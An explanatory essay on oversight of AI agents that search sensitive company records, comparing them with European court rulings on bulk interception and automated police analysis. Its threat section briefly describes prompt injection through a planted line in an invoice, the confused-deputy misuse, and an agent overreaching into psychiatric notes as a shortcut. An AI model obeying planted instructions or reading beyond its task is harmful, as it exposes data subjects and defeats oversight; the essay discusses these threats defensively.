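# Safeguards for AI agents that search sensitive data stores

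## How an AI agent searches a private data store, and who could misuse it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that run a database query, open a file or send a message. Companies now connect agents to their private records so that employees can ask a question in plain language and have the agent do the searching. The records are in data stores, which can be databases, warehouses (large databases for analysis), document archives or collections of mailboxes. Many data stores hold details about people outside the company, called data subjects, who may not know that the agent exists.

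The data store's operator has to decide who may use the agent to search it, what the agent may read, and who checks the search afterwards. States faced a similar problem when their intelligence services searched communications intercepted in bulk, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights required safeguards at every stage of a search.

### The path of one request

In a fictional example, a health insurer keeps an archive of the claims, invoices and letters of 2,000,000 claimants. Its fraud team uses an agent to look for duplicate billing, meaning two bills for one treatment. The agent makes 5,000 queries a day.

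An investigator on the team asks which clinics billed twice for the same treatment in March. The question goes first to the runtime, the ordinary software around the model. A language model only produces text, as ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026) explains, so something else has to act on that text. The runtime sends the model the question and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its input. Here the input is a query in SQL, the standard database language.

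The runtime sends the query with a credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that shows who authorised the request. OAuth is a standard for issuing such tokens. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes OAuth as the main method of authorisation in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

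The enforcement point, a component outside the model that sits between the runtime and the records, allows or refuses each request for data. It checks the credential against the permissions on file, which are rules that set which data an identity may reach and what it may do with them. If a permission covers the request, the database runs the query and returns rows. The runtime places those rows in the model's context, the text the model works from at that step, and the model then writes either another tool call or an answer. The insurer's agent would probably start with a query that groups all the March claims by claimant, date and treatment. Because two physiotherapy sessions on one day may be genuine, it would then open the invoices behind each suspicious pair before listing the clinics.

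A query here is any operation that selects some records rather than others, such as applying an SQL filter, opening a file, or running a semantic search, which ranks documents by closeness of meaning. A person-linked query is one meant to retrieve records about an identifiable person. Opening one claimant's invoice is person-linked, but the grouping query is not, although it runs across everyone who claimed in March. The number of queries is a poor measure of how much of the archive an agent has searched, because a single grouping query can cover all of it, while looking up claimants one at a time would take 400 days at 5,000 a day.

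A log records these steps as they happen: who asked, under which credential, with what query, and what came back. The runtime and the database typically keep separate logs, and the investigator's original question may appear only in the runtime's log.

The enforcement point sits outside the model so that access control does not depend on the model handling difficult cases correctly. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, reports that even strong models handle conflicting permissions and role-dependent access poorly in benchmarks. An outside check is still limited because it receives a credential and a query but usually not the investigator's reason for asking.

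### OpenAI's in-house data agent

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs an agent of this kind on its own data. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) report in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* that the company's data platform holds more than 600 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) across 70,000 datasets and has over 3,500 internal users. Employees question the agent through the chat service Slack, a web page or their programming tools. The agent looks for the right tables, writes and runs SQL queries, and tries again when a result looks wrong, for instance when a faulty filter returns no rows. It also searches company documents in Slack, Google Docs and Notion.

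The agent has pass-through permissions, meaning it can access whatever the person using it can access. Emma Tang, who heads the team behind the agent, told VentureBeat in March 2026 that it always uses the employee's personal token. If the employee doesn't have access to a table, the agent flags the missing access or uses another dataset that the employee can read. Tang favours what she called "dumb guardrails" over elaborate ones. The agent replies only in private channels or in the user's own interface, and it can write only to a temporary test area that the company wipes periodically.

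Each answer links to the underlying query results so the employee can inspect the raw data. The agent also has a memory. When a user corrects it, or when it finds a quirk in the data, it offers to save the lesson for that user or for all users. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator was still running after 22 minutes without memory, but took 1 minute 22 seconds with it. Shared memory could, in principle, bypass pass-through permissions, because a lesson drawn from a table that one employee is allowed to read can shape the answer given to a colleague who is not.

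The platform has grown since January. ByteByteGo, which interviewed Tang, reported that as of May 2026 it had 1.5 exabytes (1,500 petabytes) of data, 90,000 datasets and about 4,000 internal users, though the same article elsewhere gives 5,500 users. Both user counts are for the data platform as a whole. VentureBeat reported only that thousands of employees use the agent every day. Nearly all public information about the system comes from OpenAI's own staff, which is a reason for caution about their claim that its guardrails are sufficient.

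OpenAI built the internal tool around its own tables and permissions, and in March it told VentureBeat that it had no plans to turn the tool into a product. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) introduced a Data agent that other companies can buy as part of ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. In *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026), an OpenAI manager describes the product as a generalised version of the internal tool. It connects to warehouses such as Snowflake, Databricks and Google BigQuery, to files in Google Drive and SharePoint, and to dashboards such as Tableau, and it combines what it finds across them.

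### What changes when an agent does the searching

A skilled analyst could run any of the insurer's queries by hand, but agents run more of them. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 104 questions like those staff ask about company records. The agents averaged nine to ten database queries per question, and one averaged 38.5 on its hardest question. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) counted 12.67 SQL queries per task in 44 runs of OpenAI's o3 model. Analysts need several attempts too, so the bigger change is probably who asks the questions. Tang's team says that non-technical staff now run analyses they once could not, and Ma and colleagues cite 1.2 million queries a month through QueryGPT, a tool at the ride-hailing company Uber.

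Liu and colleagues estimate that one agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. But the agents that Ma and colleagues tested mostly made one call at a time and sent parallel calls on fewer than a tenth of their turns, though one burst reached 100 calls at once. Even a slow agent can make queries faster than a person can review them. The insurer's agent makes one every 17 seconds, day and night, and a supervisor who spent a minute on each would need 83 hours to review one day's queries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (2026) that agents can outpace human monitoring and that malicious behaviour may go unnoticed as a result.

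Agents also write their queries as they work, whereas conventional claims software sends queries that a developer wrote and tested beforehand. Most of an agent's queries explore the database rather than try to answer the question. In the runs that Liu and colleagues labelled, on average about seven of the 12.67 queries explored what the tables and columns held, about four tried part of the answer, and just over one tried all of it. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which agents that lack full knowledge of a database send many tiny probes to find out what it contains. This exploration can expose personal data because it includes pulling sample rows, and a sample row from the insurer's archive is a real person's claim.

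The investigator sees little of the agent's search. A simple question-and-answer interface issues one query that the user could read, as Lahjouji and Colaco point out, whereas a more autonomous agent picks its own sources and retrieves more than it returns. Narrow permissions for such an agent are hard to write in advance. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

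An agent can also join records from separate sources. Every question in the benchmark of Ma and colleagues spans at least two databases, and some span six. In 73% of the questions, the agent had to match identifiers that were formatted differently, such as "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another. Such mismatches have often kept records about the same person apart by accident, and an agent that can reconcile them removes that protection. It can also reconcile them wrongly. The best agent in the test, running GPT-5.5, gave the right answer 57% of the time on a single attempt. Newer models have since overtaken it, but a false match at the insurer could still lead to a fraud inquiry into the wrong clinic. Even when the match is correct, Booth and colleagues leave open how sensitive the combined data become and whether a user who may see each part may also see the whole.

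The remaining change, which has no real equivalent in an analyst's work, is that the model may act on text in a document as if it were an instruction from the investigator. An analyst treats a sentence in a claimant's letter as evidence, but the model receives the letter and the investigator's question as text in the same context. Claimants, clinics and lawyers wrote much of the insurer's archive, so outsiders can put words in front of the agent by sending the company a document.

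An agent can therefore leak private details in more places than a chatbot can. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that a chatbot's developer could protect privacy at one point by filtering the final answer. An agent can expose the same details before it answers, in its queries, the rows it gets back, the input it gives to other tools or the notes it writes to memory.

### Five threats

The six cyber agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad access to sensitive data. A medical claims archive is sensitive, so an insurer that lets an agent search one is going against that advice and needs to know what it is defending against. In each of the five cases below, the query can have a valid credential and stay within the permissions on file, so an access check at the enforcement point may let it through.

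- *Planted instructions.* Someone places text in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A clinic could hide a line in an invoice that directs the insurer's agent to pass over the clinic's own bills, or to send other claimants' records to an outside address.

- *Stolen access.* An intruder obtains the token or key that the agent uses, or takes over the account of an employee who may use the agent, and searches under that identity. The database answers as it would answer the rightful user, and the log shows the wrong name.

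- *Misuse by staff.* An employee with legitimate access to the agent uses it for private ends, such as reading a former partner's medical claims. If the agent's permissions are wider than the employee's own, the employee can also have it fetch records that they could not open themselves, a pattern that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call the "confused deputy".

- *Misuse by the organisation itself.* Management turns the agent to a purpose for which the data subjects never gave their records, as when the insurer searches an archive of paid claims for customers whose illnesses make them expensive to keep. Nobody has to steal a credential or break an internal rule, because the people responsible also set the permissions and hold the logs.

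- *Overreach by the agent.* With no attacker and an honest user, the agent reads or does more than its task requires, because it misinterprets the request or because a wider search is a shortcut to the result. Sent to find duplicate bills, it might open the psychiatric notes of every claimant who has two invoices from the same day.

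## What the European Court of Human Rights required of bulk interception

The British and Swedish intelligence services had a legal basis for intercepting communications in bulk, just as the insurer's agent has a valid credential. The European Court of Human Rights had to decide what else the law must contain to prevent abuse. The court hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the convention protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference is in accordance with the law, pursues a legitimate aim such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society".

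On 25 May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, a bench of 17 judges, ruled against Britain and Sweden in two cases on bulk interception, but accepted that a state may intercept in bulk if it meets certain conditions. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned complaints from 16 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the journalist Alice Ross. They applied to the court after Edward Snowden leaked files on British and American surveillance in 2013, believing that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had probably intercepted their communications. *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021) concerned a similar complaint by a Stockholm foundation against Sweden's signals agency, the FRA. Lubin (2022), in *Big Brother Watch v. UK (Eur. Ct. H.R. Grand Chamber)*, describes the British case as the Grand Chamber's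 first on bulk interception since Snowden's leaks.

### Why the court dropped "reasonable suspicion"

In targeted interception, the authorities monitor a chosen person's communications, whereas in bulk interception they choose a channel. International internet traffic runs mainly through undersea cables that together carry about 100,000 channels, known as bearers, and an intelligence service that taps a bearer appears to collect everything it carries. Software then applies search terms, called selectors in interception law, to find what an analyst should read. A strong selector, such as an email address, is tied to an identifiable person.

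GCHQ had two bulk interception systems. One compared traffic with a list of identifiers of known targets and discarded whatever did not match. The other ran complex queries on a smaller set of bearers to produce an index, and analysts could open only items listed in it.

The court already required six minimum safeguards for targeted interception (paragraph 335 of the UK judgment). National law had to state which offences could lead to interception, which categories of people it could affect, how long it could last, how the authorities would examine, use and store the material, what precautions applied to sharing it, and when they had to erase it. The court had applied these safeguards to German and British bulk interception in 2006 and 2008. By 2021 it considered that approach out of date, partly because people now do so much online that the same kind of surveillance reaches far more of their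 lives.

The court also found that bulk and targeted interception differ in purpose (paragraphs 343 to 347). States generally direct bulk interception at international communications, often those of people abroad whom they could not otherwise monitor. They use it mainly to gather foreign intelligence and to detect cyberattacks, espionage and terrorism, whereas most of the court's earlier cases on targeted interception concerned criminal investigations.

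In paragraph 348 the court therefore set aside the first two of the six safeguards, on offences and categories of people. It also set aside "reasonable suspicion", the requirement that the authorities have grounds to suspect someone before they intercept. It reasoned that bulk interception is in principle preventive. A service looking for an unknown plot has no suspect and may have no crime to identify. National law must instead clearly set out the grounds for bulk interception and the circumstances in which the authorities may intercept an individual's communications. The other four safeguards still apply.

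This reasoning is weaker where a service already knows whom it is looking for. The court acknowledged in paragraph 346 that services use bulk interception against specified individuals by applying strong selectors to the intercepted traffic. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak argued in a separate opinion that this use closely resembles targeted interception. They would have let a service inspect a person's communications only if it could show an objective observer that the person might be involved in activities against a specific national security interest, or in contact with someone who was. The majority instead relied on procedural rules for strong selectors.

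### Intrusion grows from stage to stage

The European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages (paragraphs 325 to 329), while noting that they may overlap or come in a different order:

1. The service intercepts communications and keeps them for an initial period, along with the communications data, which show such things as who contacted whom, when and from where. It may filter out some material that is unlikely to be useful.
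2. The service applies selectors and complex queries to what it has kept, mostly by automated means. If it uses strong selectors, it may begin to target individuals here.
3. An analyst examines the selected material for the first time.
4. The service stores the results and uses them, for example in an intelligence report or by sharing them with another agency or a foreign state.

The court held that Article 8 applies at every stage of bulk interception (paragraph 330), rejecting the UK government's argument that the only meaningful interference with privacy came when somebody selected a communication for examination. Under the court's earlier case law, storing data about someone's private life is itself an interference, even if the data are coded so that only a computer can make them intelligible. But the court considered the interference fairly minor when a service intercepts communications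 and immediately discards some of them. The interference becomes more serious as the process continues, and the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst reads the content or studies information about a particular person.

The court supported this scale with a report by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which had found that the main interference occurs when agencies process or access stored personal data. Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak objected that the first stage is already serious. It probably gives the state the communications of millions of people, and people who think the state may be listening can change their behaviour before an analyst reads anything. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, writing separately, dismissed the court's views on the degree of interference as "educated guesses" because the UK had not told the judges how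 many selectors it used or exactly how it chose bearers.

The court was not persuaded that acquiring communications data is less intrusive than acquiring content, because communications data can reveal a person's location, contacts and habits, especially in bulk (paragraphs 342 and 363). It required the same safeguards for both, though the legal rules for each need not be identical.

### Safeguards from the first decision to the last

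Because the intrusion grows, the court did not rely on a single check at the start. Paragraph 350 requires "end-to-end safeguards", which have three cornerstones:

- At each stage, someone must assess whether the measures are necessary and proportionate.
- An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, when the service defines its object and scope.
- The operation must be subject to supervision, meaning continuing checks by an independent authority, and to independent after-the-fact review.

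The body that authorises bulk interception need not be a court, but it must be independent of the executive. The service must tell this body the purpose of the interception and the bearers or routes likely to be intercepted, so that it can judge whether both are justified (paragraphs 351 and 352).

The British and Dutch governments said that having to explain selectors in the authorisation would seriously reduce the effectiveness of bulk interception. The court accepted that listing every selector might not be feasible, because services use so many and often need to change them. But selectors determine what an analyst can see, so the court required the authorisation to identify at least the types or categories to be used (paragraphs 353 and 354).

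Using strong selectors requires extra safeguards. Under paragraph 355, the service must justify the use of each one as necessary and proportionate and record the justification carefully. It must then obtain prior internal authorisation, which includes a separate and objective check of the justification. Because the authorisation is internal, a colleague can give it. Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak doubted that a person with organisational ties to the requester could judge the request impartially, and they wanted a judge to decide. Pinto de Albuquerque also wanted a judge to decide. He argued that judicial approval could work at scale, based on his experience as a criminal judge in cases where the police often asked for vast amounts of communications data.

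The majority did require independent approval for searches involving journalists, under Article 10 of the convention, which protects freedom of expression. A service needs authorisation from a judge or another independent and impartial body before using a selector known to be connected to a journalist, or one very likely to bring up confidential journalistic material. That body must ask whether an overriding public interest justifies the search and whether something less intrusive would do (paragraph 448). If the service comes across such material by accident, it needs similar approval to go on storing and examining it (paragraph 450).

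An independent authority must supervise every stage, from the first authorisation to the deletion of the material, and must be able to assess necessity and proportionality for itself. The service must keep detailed records at each stage to make this possible (paragraph 356).

After the search, anyone who suspects interception must have an effective remedy (paragraphs 357 to 359). The court did not require the state to notify the people affected, reasoning that secrecy exceptions could make a duty to notify largely ineffective and that a remedy open to anyone with a suspicion might even work better. Where there is no notification, the reviewing body must be independent of the executive and follow a fair procedure that lets both sides argue their case as far as possible. It must give reasons and be able to issue binding orders, for instance to stop unlawful interception or destroy the material.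 Pinto de Albuquerque objected that such a remedy is purely theoretical for people who do not know that a service has intercepted their communications.

### The eight criteria and how the two states fared

Paragraph 361 of the UK judgment lists eight matters that national law must define clearly. The table gives the court's finding on each and cites the relevant paragraphs of the judgment concerned.

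| What national law must define | UK | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The grounds for authorising bulk interception | Fairly wide, so other safeguards had to compensate (368–371) | Clear, with eight listed purposes (284–288) |
| 2. The circumstances in which an individual's communications may be intercepted | Clear enough (372–376) | Clear enough (289–294) |
| 3. The procedure for authorisation | Deficient (377–383) | Sound, with prior review by a court (295–302) |
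| 4. The procedures for selecting, examining and using material | Adequate apart from the rules on selectors and a vague certificate (384–391) | Adequate (303–316) |
| 5. The precautions for sharing material with others | Adequate (392–399) | Deficient for transfers abroad (317–330) |
| 6. The limits on duration and storage, and the rules on erasure | Adequate (400–405) | Mostly clear, with a gap in the rules on destruction (331–344) |
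| 7. Independent supervision, and the supervisor's powers to deal with breaches | Effective (406–412) | Effective (345–353) |
| 8. Independent after-the-fact review, and the reviewer's powers to deal with breaches | Effective (413–415) | Deficient (354–364) |

The court found three fundamental deficiencies in the UK regime (paragraph 425). The Secretary of State, a government minister, authorised interception without approval from an independent body. Warrant applications did not have to state the categories of selectors. Analysts had to record a reason for each selector, but nobody had to approve strong selectors beforehand. Vague certificates made these deficiencies worse. The minister issued one with each warrant to limit what analysts could examine, but its terms could be as broad as "material providing intelligence on terrorism", which the court thought too imprecise to restrict analysts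 meaningfully (paragraphs 386 and 387).

All 17 judges found that the UK's bulk interception violated Article 8, according to ROL Platform's *UK violated human rights by bulk intercepting regime*. The court also found a breach of Article 10, because the UK did not require independent approval for selectors connected to journalists. The judgment concerned the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which was in force when the applicants complained. The court did not decide whether the UK's 2016 legislation meets the standard.

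The European Court of Human Rights praised Sweden's system of prior authorisation, in which a special court examines each mission with a privacy representative present, but identified three shortcomings in paragraph 369 of its judgment. First, Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data. Second, it did not require the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency, to consider individuals' privacy before sending intelligence to foreign partners. Third, it lacked an effective after-the-fact review. The inspectorate that handled complaints also supervised the FRA, so it might have to assess its own work, and it gave complainants no reasons for its decisions. The court considered the first shortcoming limited in its effects and the other two much more serious. It found a violation by 15 votes to 2, although a smaller chamber had unanimously cleared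 Sweden in 2018.

### Strong safeguards can offset weak ones

The court makes a "global assessment" of the whole regime, including how it works in practice and any evidence of actual abuse (paragraph 360 of the UK judgment), so a state does not automatically fail if it falls short on one criterion. A regime with fairly wide grounds for interception can still comply with Article 8 if its other safeguards are strong enough to compensate (paragraph 370).

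Sweden benefited from this approach more than once. Swedish law did not oblige anyone to cancel an interception permit that was no longer needed, but the court was satisfied because the requesting authority could withdraw its request and inspectors could intervene (paragraphs 333 to 337 of the Swedish judgment). The law also did not require the FRA to log its searches; only internal instructions did. The court called this a shortcoming but, given the outside oversight, saw no reason to think that the FRA failed to keep logs (paragraph 311).

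Strong safeguards at one stage could only partly offset weak ones at another. The UK had an effective commissioner to supervise interception and a tribunal that offered a robust remedy, but the court held that these could not make up for the missing checks at the beginning. In Sweden, good authorisation and supervision could not make up for weak review at the end. The two outcomes suggest that a regime needs real checks both before and after a search, although the court did not call any single safeguard indispensable.

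A global assessment, which weighs a system's safeguards together, can accommodate different national systems, and the court said in the Swedish case that its role was not to prescribe an ideal model. But a government cannot tell in advance how far a strong safeguard will make up for a weak one. That uncertainty worried several of the judges. Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak argued that a minimum safeguard should be a requirement every state must meet, and that a global assessment erodes each safeguard by letting another stand in for it. Pinto de Albuquerque warned that intelligence services would be tempted to exploit the flexibility.

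### The charge that the court normalised mass surveillance

Many critics were more concerned about the court's acceptance of bulk interception than about the details of its test. Watt (2021), a lecturer in law at Middlesex University, wrote that the UK judgment looked like a victory for privacy campaigners but achieved almost the opposite. Pinto de Albuquerque wrote that the court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". He counted 23 European states that explicitly or implicitly prohibited untargeted bulk interception and only seven that operated it. He accused the court's majority of treating it as inevitable.

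The majority accepted bulk interception for two main reasons. First, states face terrorists, criminals and hostile foreign services who use technology to avoid detection, and some threats, such as cyberattacks, exist only in digital form (paragraphs 323 and 340 of the UK judgment). Second, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation had examined a great deal of secret material and concluded that no alternative, or combination of alternatives, could replace bulk interception (paragraph 424). The court therefore let each state decide whether to operate such a regime, but allowed states less latitude in how they run it.

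Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, argue that the court replaced a proportionality test with procedural checks. A proportionality test would compare a surveillance programme's security benefit with its harm to privacy. In their reading, the court checked only whether national law required somebody else to make that comparison, so national security became an exception to Article 8 in practice. They acknowledge that other scholars defend the emphasis on procedure as proper restraint by an international court.

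Duroy and Scheinin also doubt that bulk interception finds unknown threats. They argue that terrorism is so rare compared with ordinary communication that searching everyone's messages for plotters cannot work well. A 2015 report by the same Independent Reviewer described six cases in which bulk data had helped. Duroy and Scheinin conclude that in at least four of them, and possibly all six, the authorities were following up an existing suspicion. If so, the cases support using strong selectors against known suspects more than searching openly for unknown ones. But the published accounts are very short and redacted, and the reviewer had seen evidence that Duroy and Scheinin have not, so readers cannot determine from the public record how useful bulk interception is.

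The test has force, since two states with developed oversight systems failed it, but critics are right that its focus on procedure leaves a gap. The eight criteria specify who must approve a search, what they must record and who may review it, but not how much benefit would justify a given intrusion. A service could therefore satisfy all eight and still run a search that does more harm than good.

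Five judges disagreed with the majority about the UK's requests to foreign services for material that those services had intercepted. The majority found no violation and did not require prior independent authorisation for such requests. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque gave the example of a message between two Londoners that travels through a server in the United States. GCHQ needs prior independent authorisation to intercept the message on the cable leaving Britain, but not to get a copy of the same message from the US National Security Agency, which can intercept it at the other end.

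### How later judgments have used the test

The court's later surveillance cases have mostly applied or extended the 2021 standard. In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), a case about secret surveillance and the storage of communications data, the court again found violations of Article 8. It also said that safeguards must work in practice as well as exist on paper, though Duroy and Scheinin think it is unclear whether the court would insist on this for mass surveillance in every member state.

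*Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023) dealt with who can rely on these protections. The two applicants lived outside the UK, and the government argued that the convention did not cover them. The court held that the interference took place in the UK, where the British services intercepted, searched and used the communications. It found the same violation as in 2021. People abroad can therefore complain about a search that a service carries out in its own country.

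In 2024 the court ruled against Slovenia in *Škoberne* and against Poland in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others*. Both cases involved laws that required telecommunications companies to keep their customers' communications data, whether or not the customers were under suspicion. The Polish case also concerned the secret surveillance of individuals.

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) may be the larger departure. Russian law required messaging services to store users' communications and help the security services decrypt them. The court found that the law impaired the essence of the right to privacy. Duroy and Scheinin consider this the first Article 8 case in which the court clearly used that idea to rule out surveillance without weighing its benefits. If the court applied the same reasoning to bulk interception, some searches would be unlawful no matter how good their procedures were.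 Writing in June 2026, Duroy and Scheinin could not tell whether the court's stricter recent rulings reflect a change in its approach or a harsher standard for states outside Western Europe.

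## Which of the court's stages fit an agent, and which do not

The European Court of Human Rights designed its safeguards for intelligence services that tap cables. The table below is a proposal, not settled law, for adapting the court's four stages to an AI agent that searches a company's records. It uses the health insurer as the example.

| The court's stage | Counterpart for an agent | At the insurer | Fit |
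|---|---|---|---|
| Interception and initial retention | Connecting a data store | The company gives the agent access to its archive of claims, invoices and letters | Partial, because the insurer already holds the records |
| Applying selectors | Running queries | The agent groups the March claims, then looks up individual claimants | Good for person-linked queries, which resemble strong selectors, but weaker for exploratory ones |
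| Examination by an analyst | The model reading what a query returns | The invoices behind a suspicious pair of bills enter the model's context | Disputed |
| Storing and using the final product | Answers, memory and exports | The agent lists clinics, saves a lesson about the data and sends a file to a lawyer | Good for answers and exports, but poor for memory, which shapes later searches |

### Does reading by a machine count as examination?

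Whether a model's reading counts as examination matters because the court wanted the strongest safeguards at that stage. Suppose the insurer's agent opens the psychiatric notes of 4,000 claimants while looking for duplicate bills, then names three clinics without mentioning the notes. The insurer must be able to justify 4,000 examinations if the model's reading counts, but none if only a person can examine a record.

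In the British case, the government argued that the effect on a sender's rights was minimal if software searched a message and then discarded it, or held it for a few days in an "amorphous soup" of data (paragraphs 288 and 289 of the judgment). It said that a meaningful interference occurred only when a communication went onto the index from which analysts could choose items, or when an analyst examined it. The government added that GCHQ had to discard the overwhelming bulk of what it intercepted, and that no intelligence report could draw on a communication unless an analyst had viewed it.

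The applicants replied that interception, storage, automated processing and examination were each a separate interference (paragraph 278). They argued that advances in machine learning could make processing highly intrusive even if no person looked at the data. They said the collected data was more like a "well organised and indexed library" than a soup.

The European Court of Human Rights agreed with the applicants that Article 8 applies at every stage, although it accepted that the earliest steps intrude least (paragraphs 324 to 330). It also repeated its view that personal data need more protection when they are processed automatically.

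The judgment establishes that automated searching is an interference, but it does not settle whether software can "examine" a message. Paragraph 328 describes examination as something an analyst does. Under paragraph 330, the need for safeguards is greatest where an analyst examines content, but also "where information about a particular person will be analysed", and the paragraph does not specify who or what does the analysing. The judges were probably thinking of software that sorts messages for people to read, not software that reads them and writes the conclusions.

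People who work with surveillance powers also disagree about whether a machine's search is less intrusive than a person's. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), a study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, drew on interviews and focus groups with 14 participants from government, law enforcement and private legal practice. One government lawyer thought it important that selection by machine does not, at first, bring anything to "human consciousness". A law enforcement lawyer said that a computer should not do what a human would not be allowed to do, and that using a computer might be less intrusive only if it passed this test. The study also cites the view that the intrusion lies in collecting, storing and processing data, whether a person or an algorithm does the work.

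Janjeva and colleagues concluded that the question remains open. They acknowledge that their sample was small and included few academics, so it cannot show how widely either view is held. They finished their interviews in January 2023, and the automated tools they had in mind were mostly filters and predictive models rather than agents.

The study discusses one English case that favours the government's side. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition by South Wales Police, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and automatically deleted those that did not match. The court ruled against the police on other grounds, but called the effect on a passer-by's privacy negligible. It added that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many other people experience it. Critics answer that such a system places a whole population under surveillance,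 and that assessing one person's loss of privacy cannot capture this.

An agent's reading is harder to dismiss than that camera's. The model takes in the content of a record, can infer an illness from a list of treatments, and can carry that inference into an answer, a saved note or its next query. The two facts the UK government relied on are also missing, because the insurer keeps its archive after the search and its agent can report on records that no person has opened. So even on the government's reasoning, much of what an agent reads would matter, because somebody may use the result without any person having read the records behind it.

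A model should count as examining a record when it takes in content about an identifiable person, though it need not be treated exactly like an analyst. An investigator searching by hand might open hundreds of innocent claimants' invoices, and an agent that opens them instead spares those claimants a stranger's attention. *Proportionality Guidelines* (2022) treats whether people or machines inspect the data as one of the more important factors in judging an intrusion. It comes from the Technology Advisory Panel of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which supervises surveillance in the UK. The insurer should therefore have to justify every record the agent opens and track which of those records a person later sees.

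### The German ruling on police data analysis

*Automated data analysis* (2023), a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, is closer to the insurer's situation than cable tapping is, because the police already held the data. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Palantir's data analysis platform, Gotham, and used it to link previously separate police databases. By the December 2022 hearing, 2,099 people had access, and the police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. The databases covered victims, witnesses and people involved in traffic accidents as well as suspects. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it.

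On 16 February 2023 the court ruled that both laws were unconstitutional where they let the police use automated analysis to prevent crimes before identifying a specific danger. It held that such analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it uses, partly because the police are using the data beyond the grounds on which they collected them. The analysis can also produce new knowledge, such as a profile of someone's movements and relationships that nobody could have assembled by hand.

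German law already allowed the police to use data only for purposes compatible with the one they had collected it for. But the court observed that this rule dates from a time when people did most of the searching, and their working hours limited what they could find. Automated analysis is meant to remove that limit, so the old rule may no longer be enough. The same reasoning applies to the insurer, whose archive always contained the evidence for a profile of each claimant, but whose employees had no time to compile two million of them.

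The police need a stronger or weaker justification depending on which data they may analyse and by what methods. The court considered the intrusion less serious if matching takes seconds and a non-match leads to no police action (paragraph 86), or if the law limits how many matching steps the software may take before a person intervenes (paragraph 92). It considered the intrusion more serious if the search is open, meaning the software looks for statistical oddities instead of starting from known facts (paragraph 93). By this measure, asking the insurer's agent which clinics billed twice for one treatment is less intrusive than asking it to find anything unusual about March.

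For the most intrusive analysis, the court required an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. For the least intrusive, the ordinary purpose rule may be enough if strict limits on data and methods ensure that the analysis reveals no more than the police could realistically have found by hand.

The court was particularly wary of self-learning systems, which can refine the profiles they search for or create new ones. It said their results can become so hard to scrutinise that state oversight might be impossible, and it allowed them in police work only with special procedural safeguards (paragraph 100). A legislature that wants to permit analysis before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly rule out self-learning systems (paragraph 121).

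For human oversight, the Federal Constitutional Court required written reasons in each case for analysing particular data to prevent particular crimes (paragraph 109). Because there may be many cases, it allowed data protection officers to check them at random and to divide the work between independent officers and those inside the police.

### The EU ruling on passenger records

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a directive under which national authorities screen the booking records of air passengers entering or leaving the EU. Software compares the records with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria". Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the European Commission's explanation that these criteria draw on past and current investigations to pick out passengers who fit an abstract profile. The criteria are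 meant to find suspects the authorities do not yet know.

The court upheld the directive on 21 June 2022 but interpreted it narrowly. It barred the authorities from applying the criteria with self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also required a person to check each match. Screening in 2018 and 2019 had produced a fairly substantial number of false positives, and the court said that the system's suitability depended essentially on this check. Staff must have objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the screening was free of discrimination. The passenger must be able to understand the criteria and the program well enough to decide whether to go to court.

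Neither judgment applies to private insurers or addresses agents built on language models. Such an agent may not count as self-learning in the narrow sense, because its underlying model usually stays the same during a search. But both courts worried about software that sets its own criteria without a human check, and an agent does this whenever it writes a query. If it also saves lessons to a shared memory, one search can change how it conducts the next. An insurer could stay closer to the EU rule by having staff approve a fixed definition of a duplicate bill and using the agent only to fetch the matches, but the agent would then be much less useful.

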